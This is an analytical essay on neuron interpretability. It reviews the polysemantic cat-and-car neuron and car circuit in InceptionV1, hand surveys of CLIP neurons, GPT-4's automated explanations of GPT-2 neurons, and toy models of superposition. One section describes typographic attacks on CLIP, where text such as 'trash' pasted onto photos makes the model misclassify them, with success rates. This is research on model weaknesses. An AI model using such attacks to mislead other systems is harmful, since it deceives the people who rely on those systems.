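The most direct addition would have been a test with artificial images. The team could have drawn the outline of a cat's face or a car's front, without fur, whiskers or metal, and gradually distorted it. If a bare outline activated the neuron strongly, the cat and the car would probably be two instances of one shape. If only fairly complete cats and cars activated it strongly, the original description would be much more convincing. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, according to 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the 2026 essay.

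Weaker and negative responses could have helped too. *Feature Visualization* showed images from the whole range for neuron 4a:492, including those that pushed its total furthest below zero, but for 4e:55 it showed only what excites the neuron. Images that suppress a neuron can narrow down the explanation. A neuron that compares shapes might be suppressed by an opposite shape, whereas a neuron that stores both cats and cars has no obvious opposite.

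Another check is to read the weights coming into the neuron. If shape detectors supply most of its input, it is more likely to be detecting a shape that cats and cars share, whereas a true mixture is more likely if the cat and car inputs come from separate neurons. Separate inputs wouldn't settle the question alone, since left-facing and right-facing dog heads also reach their shared neuron by separate pathways. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) later made a similar approach into a general method, which finds the circuit behind each apparent meaning of a neuron and uses it to split the neuron into several "virtual" ones.

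AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* retells this more carefully than the original, ruling out a common cause only "as far as anyone can tell". That is a fair description, but the published work shows little effort to find such a cause.

### From wheels and windows to dogs

A polysemantic neuron shows at most that mixing occurs. The car circuit was supposed to show how and why it does.

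The circuit starts in layer 4b with neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels (4b:237, 4b:491 and 4b:373). They feed a car detector in the next layer, 4c:447. As with the curve detectors, the position of the weights matters. The car detector responds to windows towards the top of its grid and wheels towards the bottom, so a wheel above a window fits the pattern badly. This part of the circuit is easy to believe because the weights match the layout of a real car.

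Olah and colleagues found that the car detector connects to several neurons in layer 4d that seemed mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. One might have expected a better car detector in that layer. Their diagram shows three of the neurons it connects to, 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241. The network appeared to form a neuron just for cars and then spread the car signal over neurons for dogs.

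They had observed a circuit spreading one feature across many neurons, and they called this pattern superposition, the first use of the word in the Circuits work. They guessed at its purpose, writing that it would "presumably" let the network fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

A small made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose three neurons each detect a different dog feature, and a car activates all three by 1. A later neuron can recover the car by adding them up and subtracting 2:

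car = max(0, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 2)

A car gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a single dog feature gives 1 − 2, which ReLU turns into 0. The network has stored a fourth feature without using a fourth neuron. But if all three dog features appear together, the later neuron also outputs 1, even when there is no car. This is why Olah and colleagues stressed that cars and dogs rarely occur in the same place. They added that a space of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, so a large layer has room for many such arrangements.

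### Whether the network was storing a car

The team's main argument was that the network had a clean car detector in layer 4c before it mixed the car signal with other features, so the mixed neurons did not simply reflect a failure to tell cars from dogs. They concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

This is evidence against the idea that the network couldn't separate cars from dogs. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the neurons in 4d detect something cars and dogs have in common. In the dog-head circuit, too, separate detectors come first and merged neurons come later. The team interpreted the merging of dog heads as sophisticated design and the merging of cars and dogs as hidden storage. The main difference seems to be that they could see what the merged dog heads had in common.

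This evidence therefore depends on whether the label "dog detector" is accurate. If a neuron in 4d detects some property of an object's pose or shape, and dogs are just its most obvious example, a car detector is a reasonable input to it. InceptionV1 was trained to recognize about a hundred kinds of dog, so dogs would be obvious examples of many properties. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks these neurons respond to symmetrical objects directly facing the camera.

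The storage explanation predicts that some neurons in 4e or beyond combine 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241 and respond to cars as a result, and the team could have checked this. In the made-up example, the dog neurons store a car only because a later neuron adds them up in the right way. Without that neuron, the car signal affects three dog neurons but isn't stored. Olah and colleagues wrote that the network can accurately retrieve the dog feature later, but the essay doesn't identify any neuron that retrieves the car. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination", which, if correct, removes the main reason for calling this storage.

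The team could also have tested this by setting the weights from the car detector to the dog neurons to zero and checking which photographs the network then misclassified. If it made more errors on cars in general, that would support the storage explanation, especially if the network could no longer recover "car" from the later layers. If the errors depended on the car's pose, that would suggest the connections carry information about pose. The essay recommends testing whether one understands a circuit by predicting what will happen when its weights are edited, but it reports no such edit for this circuit.

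Training the network again from a different random start would also have helped. If a network combines cars and dogs only because they rarely interfere, many other pairs would work equally well, and a second network should often combine different ones. If the same pairs recurred, a shared property would be the better explanation. This test isn't perfect, because the same pairs could also recur if both networks were trained on the same images, where the same things rarely appear together. The test follows naturally from the essay's third claim, but the team hadn't yet compared models enough to attempt it.

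Even confirming that 4e:55 mixes unrelated features wouldn't have established superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without it. In the simplest, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. With two neurons A and B, cats could correspond to A + B and cars to A − B. These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet neuron A responds to both. The cat-and-car neuron fits both this arrangement and superposition, which left the car circuit as the only worked example of a network representing more features than it has neurons.

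### One circuit, presented as a recurring pattern

Olah and colleagues showed one car circuit. Cammarata, who found it with Olah in 2019, writes that it was "the only one I ever saw", and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second. Readers could reasonably assume there were many, because a few paragraphs later Olah and colleagues wrote that they had seen the same abstract patterns "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models, and listed superposition among them. Olah may have seen others, since people working on a large network see many circuits that they only partly trace and never write up.

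The authors hedged their claims. They wrote that the dog neurons "seem" to be doing something else, that the circuit "suggests" the mixing is deliberate, and that they "believe" it saves neurons. They also reported that many neurons, such as high-low frequency detectors, had baffled them at first but usually turned out to have a simple explanation. This experience could have made them more patient with 4e:55, although that is easier to say now that someone has proposed a simple explanation for it.

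They also thought researchers could study a polysemantic neuron by describing each thing it responds to, even though its connections would be hard to read.

Later writers often dropped the hedges. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, starts by treating it as established that polysemantic neurons are "caused by superposition". *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* is more careful, calling the neurons in 4d "putative dog detectors", but it describes the car neuron as connected to "many polysemantic neurons". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. The first is that neurons activate on many unrelated inputs, and the first work they cite for it is *Zoom In*.

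None of these writers relied on the two examples alone. By then researchers had also surveyed language models, and the examples probably persuaded people partly because they matched what researchers saw in other neurons.

### The unreadable last layers

The team's impression of the deeper layers also made mixing easy to believe. The *Feature Visualization* appendix goes through InceptionV1 layer by layer, and neurons that react to several unrelated concepts start to appear in layer 4d. In 5a the images become harder to interpret, though their subjects are often still specific, such as candles, brass instruments and traffic lights. In 5b, the last layer before the network scores the labels, the appendix describes "mostly nonsensical collages" and neurons that no longer seemed to match meaningful ideas.

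Cammarata remembers 5b as so full of seemingly arbitrary mixtures that it wasn't clear how to study it. 高 reports that researchers at the time thought they could understand only about 5% of the last layer's neurons, but doesn't say where the figure comes from, so it is best treated as a recollection of the general mood.

This is consistent with the optimism of *Zoom In*, because layer 5b contains less than a fifth of the neurons in the network's nine blocks. The typical neuron could be understandable even if almost none in 5b were. But the essay's detailed examples all come from layer 4e or earlier, and a reader wouldn't learn from it how hard to interpret the last layer looked.

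A poor method of making pictures can also produce a meaningless collage. *Feature Visualization* explains that pooling steps and some convolutions add checkerboard patterns to the signal that guides the optimization. A neuron in 5b has more of these steps below it than a neuron in 3b, so its pictures might well be worse even if its meaning were just as clear. According to the appendix, combining varied visualizations with dataset examples could still reveal specific subjects in 5b.

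The team also had a source of evidence about this layer that didn't depend on pictures. Each neuron in 5b affects the answer through 1,000 weights, one for each label, and sorting those weights shows which labels the neuron supports. A neuron that supported twenty breeds of terrier would be fairly easy to name, however strange its visualization. Neither the appendix nor *Zoom In* reports sorting the weights this way, or how many of the 1,024 neurons anyone had examined closely.

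## Surveys of many neurons: CLIP by hand in 2021, GPT-2 by machine in 2023

The curve detectors and the cat-and-car neuron are individual cases, so they can't show what a typical neuron is like. Cammarata later worked on two broader surveys, whose results seem to contradict each other. In 2021 he and his colleagues judged about three quarters of a small sample of neurons in CLIP to be interpretable. In 2023 he and a team had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2, and he has since put the interpretable share of those at about 1.7%. The surveys studied different models, and they also used very different definitions of "interpretable".

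### The neurons in CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet so that the output for a picture matched the output for its own caption better than the outputs for other captions. InceptionV1 only had to choose among 1,000 labels, but to match captions from the internet, a network has to recognize politicians, holidays and comic-book heroes, and it helps to read words in the picture. CLIP's image network learned to read English and, to some extent, other languages written in the Latin alphabet.

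Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models, focusing on a mid-sized one with roughly 2,560 neurons in that layer. They used feature visualizations and dataset examples. Because CLIP can read text in images, they also turned English words into images and noted which words activated each neuron most. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the word "spider". They compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, which responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or written words.

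The team sorted the neurons by hand into more than a dozen families, including neurons for people, emotions, religions, brands, holidays, art styles, fictional universes, colours and periods of time. Region neurons responded to a place's name, architecture, clothing, wildlife and famous residents, and many of them fired at the right spot on an unlabelled world map. The team estimated that about 4% of the neurons were region neurons by a fairly conservative definition, and perhaps 8% by a looser one.

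To estimate how many neurons had a clear meaning, the team examined a sample of 50. They classed 38 (76%) as interpretable, nine as polysemantic but with parts that each made sense, and three as uninterpretable so far. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from 64% to 88%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it leaves out the possibility that another researcher would have judged the same 50 neurons differently. The team reported no second opinion.

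Even so, the last layer of InceptionV1 had looked like nonsensical collages, but the team found many recognizable subjects in the corresponding layer of CLIP. By March 2021, this was a counterexample for anyone who had concluded from InceptionV1 that late layers are unreadable.

### One person neuron at every level of activation

CLIP represents most famous people by combinations of related neurons rather than by a neuron for each person. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined, probably because he appeared so often in pictures collected in 2019 and provoked such strong reactions. They studied this neuron with the method Cammarata had used on the curve detectors.

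Finding enough images for the two extremes of the neuron's range required searching through millions. Cammarata then sorted about 650 images into categories, again without seeing their activations.

Over 90% of the images with the strongest activations, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. Images with weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The most negative totals came from images of rap musicians, video games such as *Fortnite*, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Because the labelled set contained only four images about black and gay rights, the team collected twenty more from a web search without looking at their activations. These images pushed the neuron's total about three to six standard deviations below zero.

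It is hard to say whether this neuron has one meaning. Its response to Mike Pence is an error if its label is "Donald Trump", but not if the label is "Trump and the people and symbols associated with him". Goh and colleagues compared a person neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. That seems a good description, but a landscape is much harder than a single peak to summarize in the short phrases the 2023 project called for.

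Even an accurate description of a neuron's strongest activations can miss what it responds to most of the time. The team called one neuron the East Africa neuron, although it responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were far more common, and at that strength the neuron seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. The team suggested that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is visible in almost any photograph of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare.

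As with the curve detectors, this kind of labelling shows what is in the picture when the neuron fires, but not how often the subject appears without the neuron firing.

### Fooling the model with written labels

A neuron can match a concept closely and still have little effect on the model's answers, so the team looked at how CLIP uses these neurons. They fitted a simple classifier that used an average of three neurons for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The correct label was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor for a modern classifier but remarkable with so few neurons per label.

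They also worked out which image neurons count as evidence for a given caption. For "I feel jealous", the main ones were a neuron for success and a neuron for grumpiness. "Bored" combined relaxation with grumpiness, and "surprised" combined celebration with shock. To check these combinations, the team artificially raised the activation of the leading neuron on a blank image and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. Before publishing the combinations, they removed by hand the neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words, which makes the model look somewhat tidier than it is.

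The best-known test exploited the network's ability to read. If a neuron responds both to pictures of a thing and to words for it, writing the word on a different object might make the model misidentify that object. The team pasted a short text in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the model's top answer changed to the target class.

| Class the attack aimed for | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
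|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The team found "shark" by trying out the names of the classes, so its success is little evidence about neurons. But they found the other three by looking for neurons sensitive to particular kinds of text, and used what they learned about each neuron to work out how to break the model. The neuron for waste containers, which led to the most successful attack, also responds to necklaces. Evidently, a researcher can still make a good prediction from a polysemantic neuron, as long as they know about the response that the prediction relies on.

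### Philip, Philadelphia and the Philippines

A short passage about halfway through the article, headed "Polysemanticity and Conjoined Neurons", reports that many CLIP neurons respond to several unrelated things, but that these things often have "suspicious links" between them. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors.

Actors and velociraptors are unrelated, but the words "actor" and "raptor" look alike. Goh and colleagues proposed that such concepts are "conjoined", meaning that they overlap superficially in one form, here the written word, and the neuron generalizes from that overlap in several directions, to pictures of actors and to pictures of dinosaurs. The combination looks arbitrary to a researcher who sees only the pictures.

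The team offered three possible reasons for the overlap. It might be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the two words apart. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as in very large type. Or sharing a neuron might be an efficient way to pack concepts together, as the superposition hypothesis holds. The team also conceded that the links might be coincidences, because each concept takes so many forms that two concepts could easily overlap in one of them by chance.

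Cammarata now cites this "forgotten subsection" as the first appearance of recursive generalization, his name for a neuron growing from one pattern to related ones and from those to further ones. The 2021 claim was much weaker than the 2026 one, because it rested on a handful of examples, nobody had yet watched such a neuron develop during training, and superposition was still a possible explanation. The paper also exempted its most famous case, 4e:55. A note to the same passage considers whether this neuron might respond to something that cat eyes and car lights share, but rejects the idea because feature visualization had produced a complete cat's head, "whiskers and all", as well as the metal and corners of a car. But by the passage's own reasoning, a conjoined neuron would produce two complete and distinct subjects.

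Some odd combinations in CLIP have causes other than spelling. One neuron responded to words such as "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". The paper discusses this as a bias similar to those known from language models. Whether two subjects count as "unrelated" therefore depends on whether the standard is a person's judgment or the associations in the training data.

### Having GPT-4 explain GPT-2

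Language models had too many neurons to survey by hand. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to examine them, and GPT-2 XL is very small by current standards.

Bills, Cammarata and their co-authors therefore used GPT-4 to do the work. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token. The team ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activations. They then followed three steps for each neuron.

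To explain a neuron, they took the five 64-token excerpts on which it activated most strongly. They set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes. They then gave GPT-4 the tokens with their numbers, and it wrote a short description, such as "words related to the military".

In the second step, GPT-4 simulated the neuron. It received the description and new text, but not the neuron's activations, and predicted the activation at each token. A good description should let a reader who knows nothing else about the neuron predict where it fires.

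The third step compared the guesses with the real activations. The score was their correlation. If aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)² )

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 1.8. The numerator is 54 and the denominator is √(48 × 64.8), or about 55.8, so the score is about 0.97.

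The simulation missed the weaker activation completely but still scored 0.97. If it had caught the weaker one and missed the stronger one, guessing 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, it would have scored exactly 0. So the score depends mostly on the strongest activations. It also doesn't depend on scale, since a simulation of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 would also score 0.97.

The team had a more demanding test as well. They could replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and see how much its predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula in essentially this form:

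ablation score = 1 − D(simulated, real) / D(average, real)

Here D measures how much GPT-2's next-token predictions change when simulated activations, or a constant average value, replace the neuron's real activations. A score of 1 means GPT-2 predicts exactly as before, and 0 means the explanation is no more useful than the constant. This test takes a lot of compute because GPT-2 has to run again for every neuron. The team found the simple correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

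### What the scores looked like

The scores were low, averaging about 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Bills and colleagues found just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. They added that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had explained many interesting ones poorly.

Scores fell towards the later layers of GPT-2 XL, and fell steeply when the team applied the method to larger models. This was discouraging because the purpose of the project was to use the method on the largest models. Bills and colleagues suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, as the team had also seen in InceptionV1.

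Human contractors also wrote explanations for some of the neurons, and the team scored them the same way. The contractors' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so GPT-4's weaknesses as an explainer can account for only part of its low scores.

In a further experiment, the team searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 this raised the average score from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for the directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that neurons are the wrong units, because the procedure adjusted the directions to raise the score itself, so a high score was likely whether or not GPT-2 uses those directions.

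That experiment also helps explain the 1.7% figure. Cammarata calls it the share of interpretable neurons "by our most generous measure" but doesn't give the threshold. According to Atkinson and Feucht, about 1.5% of neurons score above 0.718, so a cut-off near 0.7 would give about 1.7%, or some 5,200 neurons. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, and 0.7² is 0.49. So the 1.7% are probably the neurons for which GPT-4's short description predicted about half or more of the variation in activation.

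The number of neurons counted depends heavily on the cut-off, which is arbitrary. Raising it from about 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the count by a factor of five.

### Why a neuron can score badly

A low score may mean that the neuron has no short explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* quotes Jeff Wu, one of the project's leaders, as saying that many neurons "activate on five or six different things, but there's no discernible pattern". He added that sometimes there was a pattern but GPT-4 failed to find it.

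One can work out roughly what mixing would do to a score. Suppose that a neuron has k unrelated triggers, all rare, equally common and equally strong, and that GPT-4 describes one of them perfectly and misses the others. Then the correlation is approximately

score ≈ 1 / √k

With two triggers this gives about 0.71, so a textbook polysemantic neuron could narrowly pass a cut-off of 0.7 and count as interpretable. With six triggers it gives 0.41, still far above the average for GPT-2. A neuron would need about 44 triggers to bring the score down to 0.15. Real neurons are less tidy, but the calculation suggests that the mixing Wu described can't explain such a low average on its own. Many of the explanations or simulations must have failed even for one trigger, or else the neurons' activity on ordinary text varied in ways no short phrase could capture.

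The explainer worked from only five excerpts, all from the top of a neuron's range. Excerpts chosen this way would have led to the wrong account of CLIP's East Africa neuron. They also couldn't show what a neuron's negative values mean, because the procedure had set those to zero, though Cammarata had pointed out in 2021 that negative values were often interpretable. The team tried adding excerpts with weaker activations, but this lowered the scores. More capable explainers scored higher, and so did explanations that GPT-4 had revised after looking at possible counterexamples.

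Requiring a single short description also limited the explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system where several AI agents split a neuron's behaviour into separate components, describe each one and revise the descriptions against the real activations. Across three newer language models, its explanations correlated better with the activations than explanations written in one pass. So neurons that do badly with one short summary may still be describable. But the result doesn't show whether the components are related, which is what Cammarata and those who believe in superposition disagree about.

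The simulator can fail even when the explanation is right. One neuron the team found responds when a text breaks a pattern. To simulate it from a short description, GPT-4 has to identify the pattern and the break, then predict a high activation for the right token. If it can't, the neuron gets a low score and looks hard to interpret. Larger simulators did better, but according to Atkinson and Feucht none reached human performance. The low scores for human explanations may also reflect simulator failures, because those scores came from machine simulations too.

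The choice of text also affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so random text may contain hardly any strong activations. The team therefore also used a mixture of five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. This produced higher scores, which is presumably why Cammarata calls the measure behind the 1.7% generous. The mixture can also hide mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires at 8 on the word "stop", but only after "don't", and its explanation is just "the word stop". If every "stop" in the scoring text follows "don't", the simulation is perfect and the score is 1. But if a five-token text contains one "stop" that follows "don't" and one that doesn't, the real activations are 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, the simulated ones are 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, and the score drops to 0.61. Excerpts chosen because the neuron fires strongly will rarely contain a "stop" that doesn't follow "don't".

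### High scores that meant little

The example of "stop" comes from EleutherAI, a research group that later tested other ways of scoring explanations and argued that simulation favours explanations that are too broad. The 2023 team had already noticed the same problem. Leo Gao, one of its members, found a neuron for the phrase "don't stop" and was the first to see that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too general.

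A good explanation of a neuron has to pass two tests. The thing it describes should be present when the neuron fires, and the neuron should fire when that thing is present. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most evaluations of neuron explanations check only the first, and only for the strongest activations. Cammarata's labelling of the CLIP neurons also checked only the first, but it covered the whole range of activations.

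Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied both tests to 300 of the explanations that the GPT-2 project's own method had scored highest. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on the thing described and on nothing else. They combined the two success rates into a single number called F1, which is 1 if an explanation passes both tests every time. The result was 0.56, which is what a 56% success rate on each test would give.

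They then intervened on the neurons' activations to test whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations implied, and found little or no effect. I would put less weight on this result, because GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands of neurons and several may carry similar information, so changing one could have little effect even if its description were perfect. Bills and colleagues had also made no claim about effects. They warned that their method described only the text a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, might help the model predict a capital letter or keep count of sentences.

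The first result is more serious because it means the 2023 test gave high marks to poor explanations. Most of the neurons that passed may not have been well understood, so even 1.7% could overstate what the researchers knew. But the same flaw makes the test a doubtful basis for declaring the other 98.3% uninterpretable.

The same doubts apply to any comparison with CLIP. The 76% for CLIP came from researchers judging whether pictures from one layer made sense, while the 1.7% came from a machine predicting activations token by token, across all 48 layers, from a short phrase. If someone had simulated the East Africa neuron from a description of its strongest activations, it would probably have scored badly, even though the team understood it fairly well. And if Cammarata had read the top excerpts of 50 GPT-2 neurons himself, he would very likely have called more than one of them interpretable.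 Language models may have been harder to interpret than CLIP in 2023, but we can't tell from these two numbers by how much.

### How the low count spread

Readers took the GPT-2 result as confirmation of what they already suspected. In the 2023 forum discussion *New OpenAI Paper*, one commenter welcomed the project but didn't expect much from its approach. Another doubted that every neuron could have an explanation, citing superposition and polysemanticity.

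Later accounts mostly repeat the stricter count of about 1,000 neurons, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives as 0.33% of the total. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says the explanations failed for the vast majority of neurons, partly because many have "no direct correspondence to human-understandable concepts". Bills and colleagues had said only that neurons could be highly polysemantic, or could represent single concepts for which people have no words. Their experiment couldn't distinguish either possibility from a poor explainer or a poor simulator.

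Cammarata cites the 1.7% figure to show how bad things looked in 2023, alongside a study by the AI company Anthropic in which the median neuron of a much smaller model scored 0 points out of 14. His newer results look dramatic next to both figures, but he got them with different tools and a different standard, mostly on other models, so part of the contrast with the 1.7% must come from the change of method. His 2026 audit of GPT-2 XL is a fairer comparison because it at least studies the same model.

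According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most work on automated interpretability builds on the explain-and-simulate procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced. Researchers soon applied it to the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network, which they found easier to interpret than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the features in a single public collection of sparse autoencoders would need tens of millions of explanations, about a hundred times the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

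## Superposition theory and the move away from studying neurons directly

When Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues proposed superposition in 2020, it was a guess based on one circuit. By 2023, it was the usual reason for studying something other than neurons. The low scores for GPT-2 also supported this move, but they only suggested that neurons were hard to interpret. Superposition gave a reason for the difficulty and indicated what to study instead.

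Most of the theory comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Olah, who was at Anthropic by then, suggested the toy model. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so it isn't possible to check whether the features outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore built tiny networks and chose the features themselves.

### A network with a known list of features

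The basic toy network receives a list of n numbers, compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, and tries to recover the original. Each of the n numbers is the strength of one feature. In a real image model, one of them might measure how much a patch of the image looks like a floppy ear. The whole network is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the original list, h is the compressed one and x′ is the attempted reconstruction. W is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i gets in the compressed space. The network uses the same table, turned on its side, to get the features back, so the reconstruction of feature i is

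x′ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

If two directions are at right angles, Wᵢ · Wⱼ is zero and the two features don't affect each other. Otherwise, some of feature j leaks into the reconstruction of feature i, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

They controlled two properties of the features. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. When a feature is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance, Iᵢ, sets how much an error in feature i costs. Training minimizes

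L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, which is an old and well-understood result. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as the features are usually present. But as they become rarer, the network starts to store extra features in directions that overlap.

The simplest overlap puts two features on one dimension, with opposite signs. When only the first is present, the total for the second is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The arrangement fails only when both are present. In one example, a network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When all five were always present, it stored only two. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

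### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the five directions are 72 degrees apart, with the same squared length r² and the same bias b. The product of two directions is r² times the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. If one feature is present with a value of 1, its own reconstruction should be 1 and its neighbours' should be 0:

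r² + b = 1

0.309 r² + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.691 r² = 1, so r² is about 1.447 and b is about −0.447. The two features further away get −1.171 − 0.447, which is negative, so the ReLU turns it into 0. The network therefore recovers a list of five numbers exactly from two.

It does worse when two features are present at once:

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
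|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the network recovers both but overstates their values. When features 1 and 3 are active, each lowers the other's total to 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.447 from each. The bias cancels only one of these contributions, so feature 2 appears in the output even though it was absent from the input.

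Even with a single feature, the recovery is exact only at a value of 1. A value of 0.5 comes back as about 0.28, and anything below about 0.31 comes back as zero. The toy networks were trained on values throughout the range, so their numbers would differ somewhat. But Elhage and colleagues found the same combination of a negative bias and longer directions to compensate for it.

The pentagon works better when features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is equally important and is either 0 or 1. If each is present 5% of the time, about 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03. A network that uses one dimension for each of two features, and outputs the average value for the other three, has an error of about 0.14. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error rises to about 1.5, twice the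 other network's 0.75.

### What carries over to real neurons

The experiments show that overlap can help a network when features rarely occur together, and that ordinary training can find such arrangements. Before this, it was reasonable to doubt that a network could represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic results independently, and their comments appeared with the paper.

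However, the two dimensions of the pentagon aren't neurons in the usual sense. There is no ReLU on the compressed list, so rotating the whole pentagon by any angle wouldn't change the network's behavior. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only when something, such as a ReLU, makes the individual dimensions special. They call this a privileged basis.

Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to Cammarata's examples. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron handled a single one. As the features became rarer, a few neurons started to mix the less important ones, and eventually every neuron was highly polysemantic. Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would seem to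 reflect only its main feature, and the mixing would show only in the weaker ones. So anyone who wants to refute superposition has to look at weak activations, even though interpreting them is tedious.

These experiments can't show that neurons in real networks do the same, because Elhage and colleagues built in the conditions that make superposition useful. They chose to have more features than dimensions, and in most experiments the features occurred independently of one another, whereas real features often come in related groups, such as fur, ears and eyes.

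When Elhage and colleagues added such relations, the network tended to put features that usually occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. If two features usually occurred together and there was room for only one, the network sometimes stored their combination, (a + b)/√2, without distinguishing the two. That looks more like forming a broader concept than hiding one concept inside another.

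Even in the toy model, the groupings needn't be arbitrary. Cammarata describes superposition as a knot that the network "could have folded in many almost equally good ways", which means that a researcher can learn almost nothing from what a neuron groups together. This description fits the toy networks with independent, identical features. But Elhage and colleagues expected correlations to strongly influence which features share a neuron, and they warned against assuming that the groupings would differ at random between models.

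They also reined in a claim from *Zoom In*, which had pointed to the exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from short summaries, give a tighter limit for the toy model. Up to a constant factor, m has to be at least

n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S))

If sparsity is fixed, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. But many more features can fit if they are rarer.

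Elhage and colleagues' evidence about real networks was mainly the observations that had prompted the hypothesis. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and they suggested that this is because abstract features are rarer than edges. The explanation is sensible, but it isn't much of a test because researchers already knew what the later layers looked like. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

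### Why Anthropic turned to a second model

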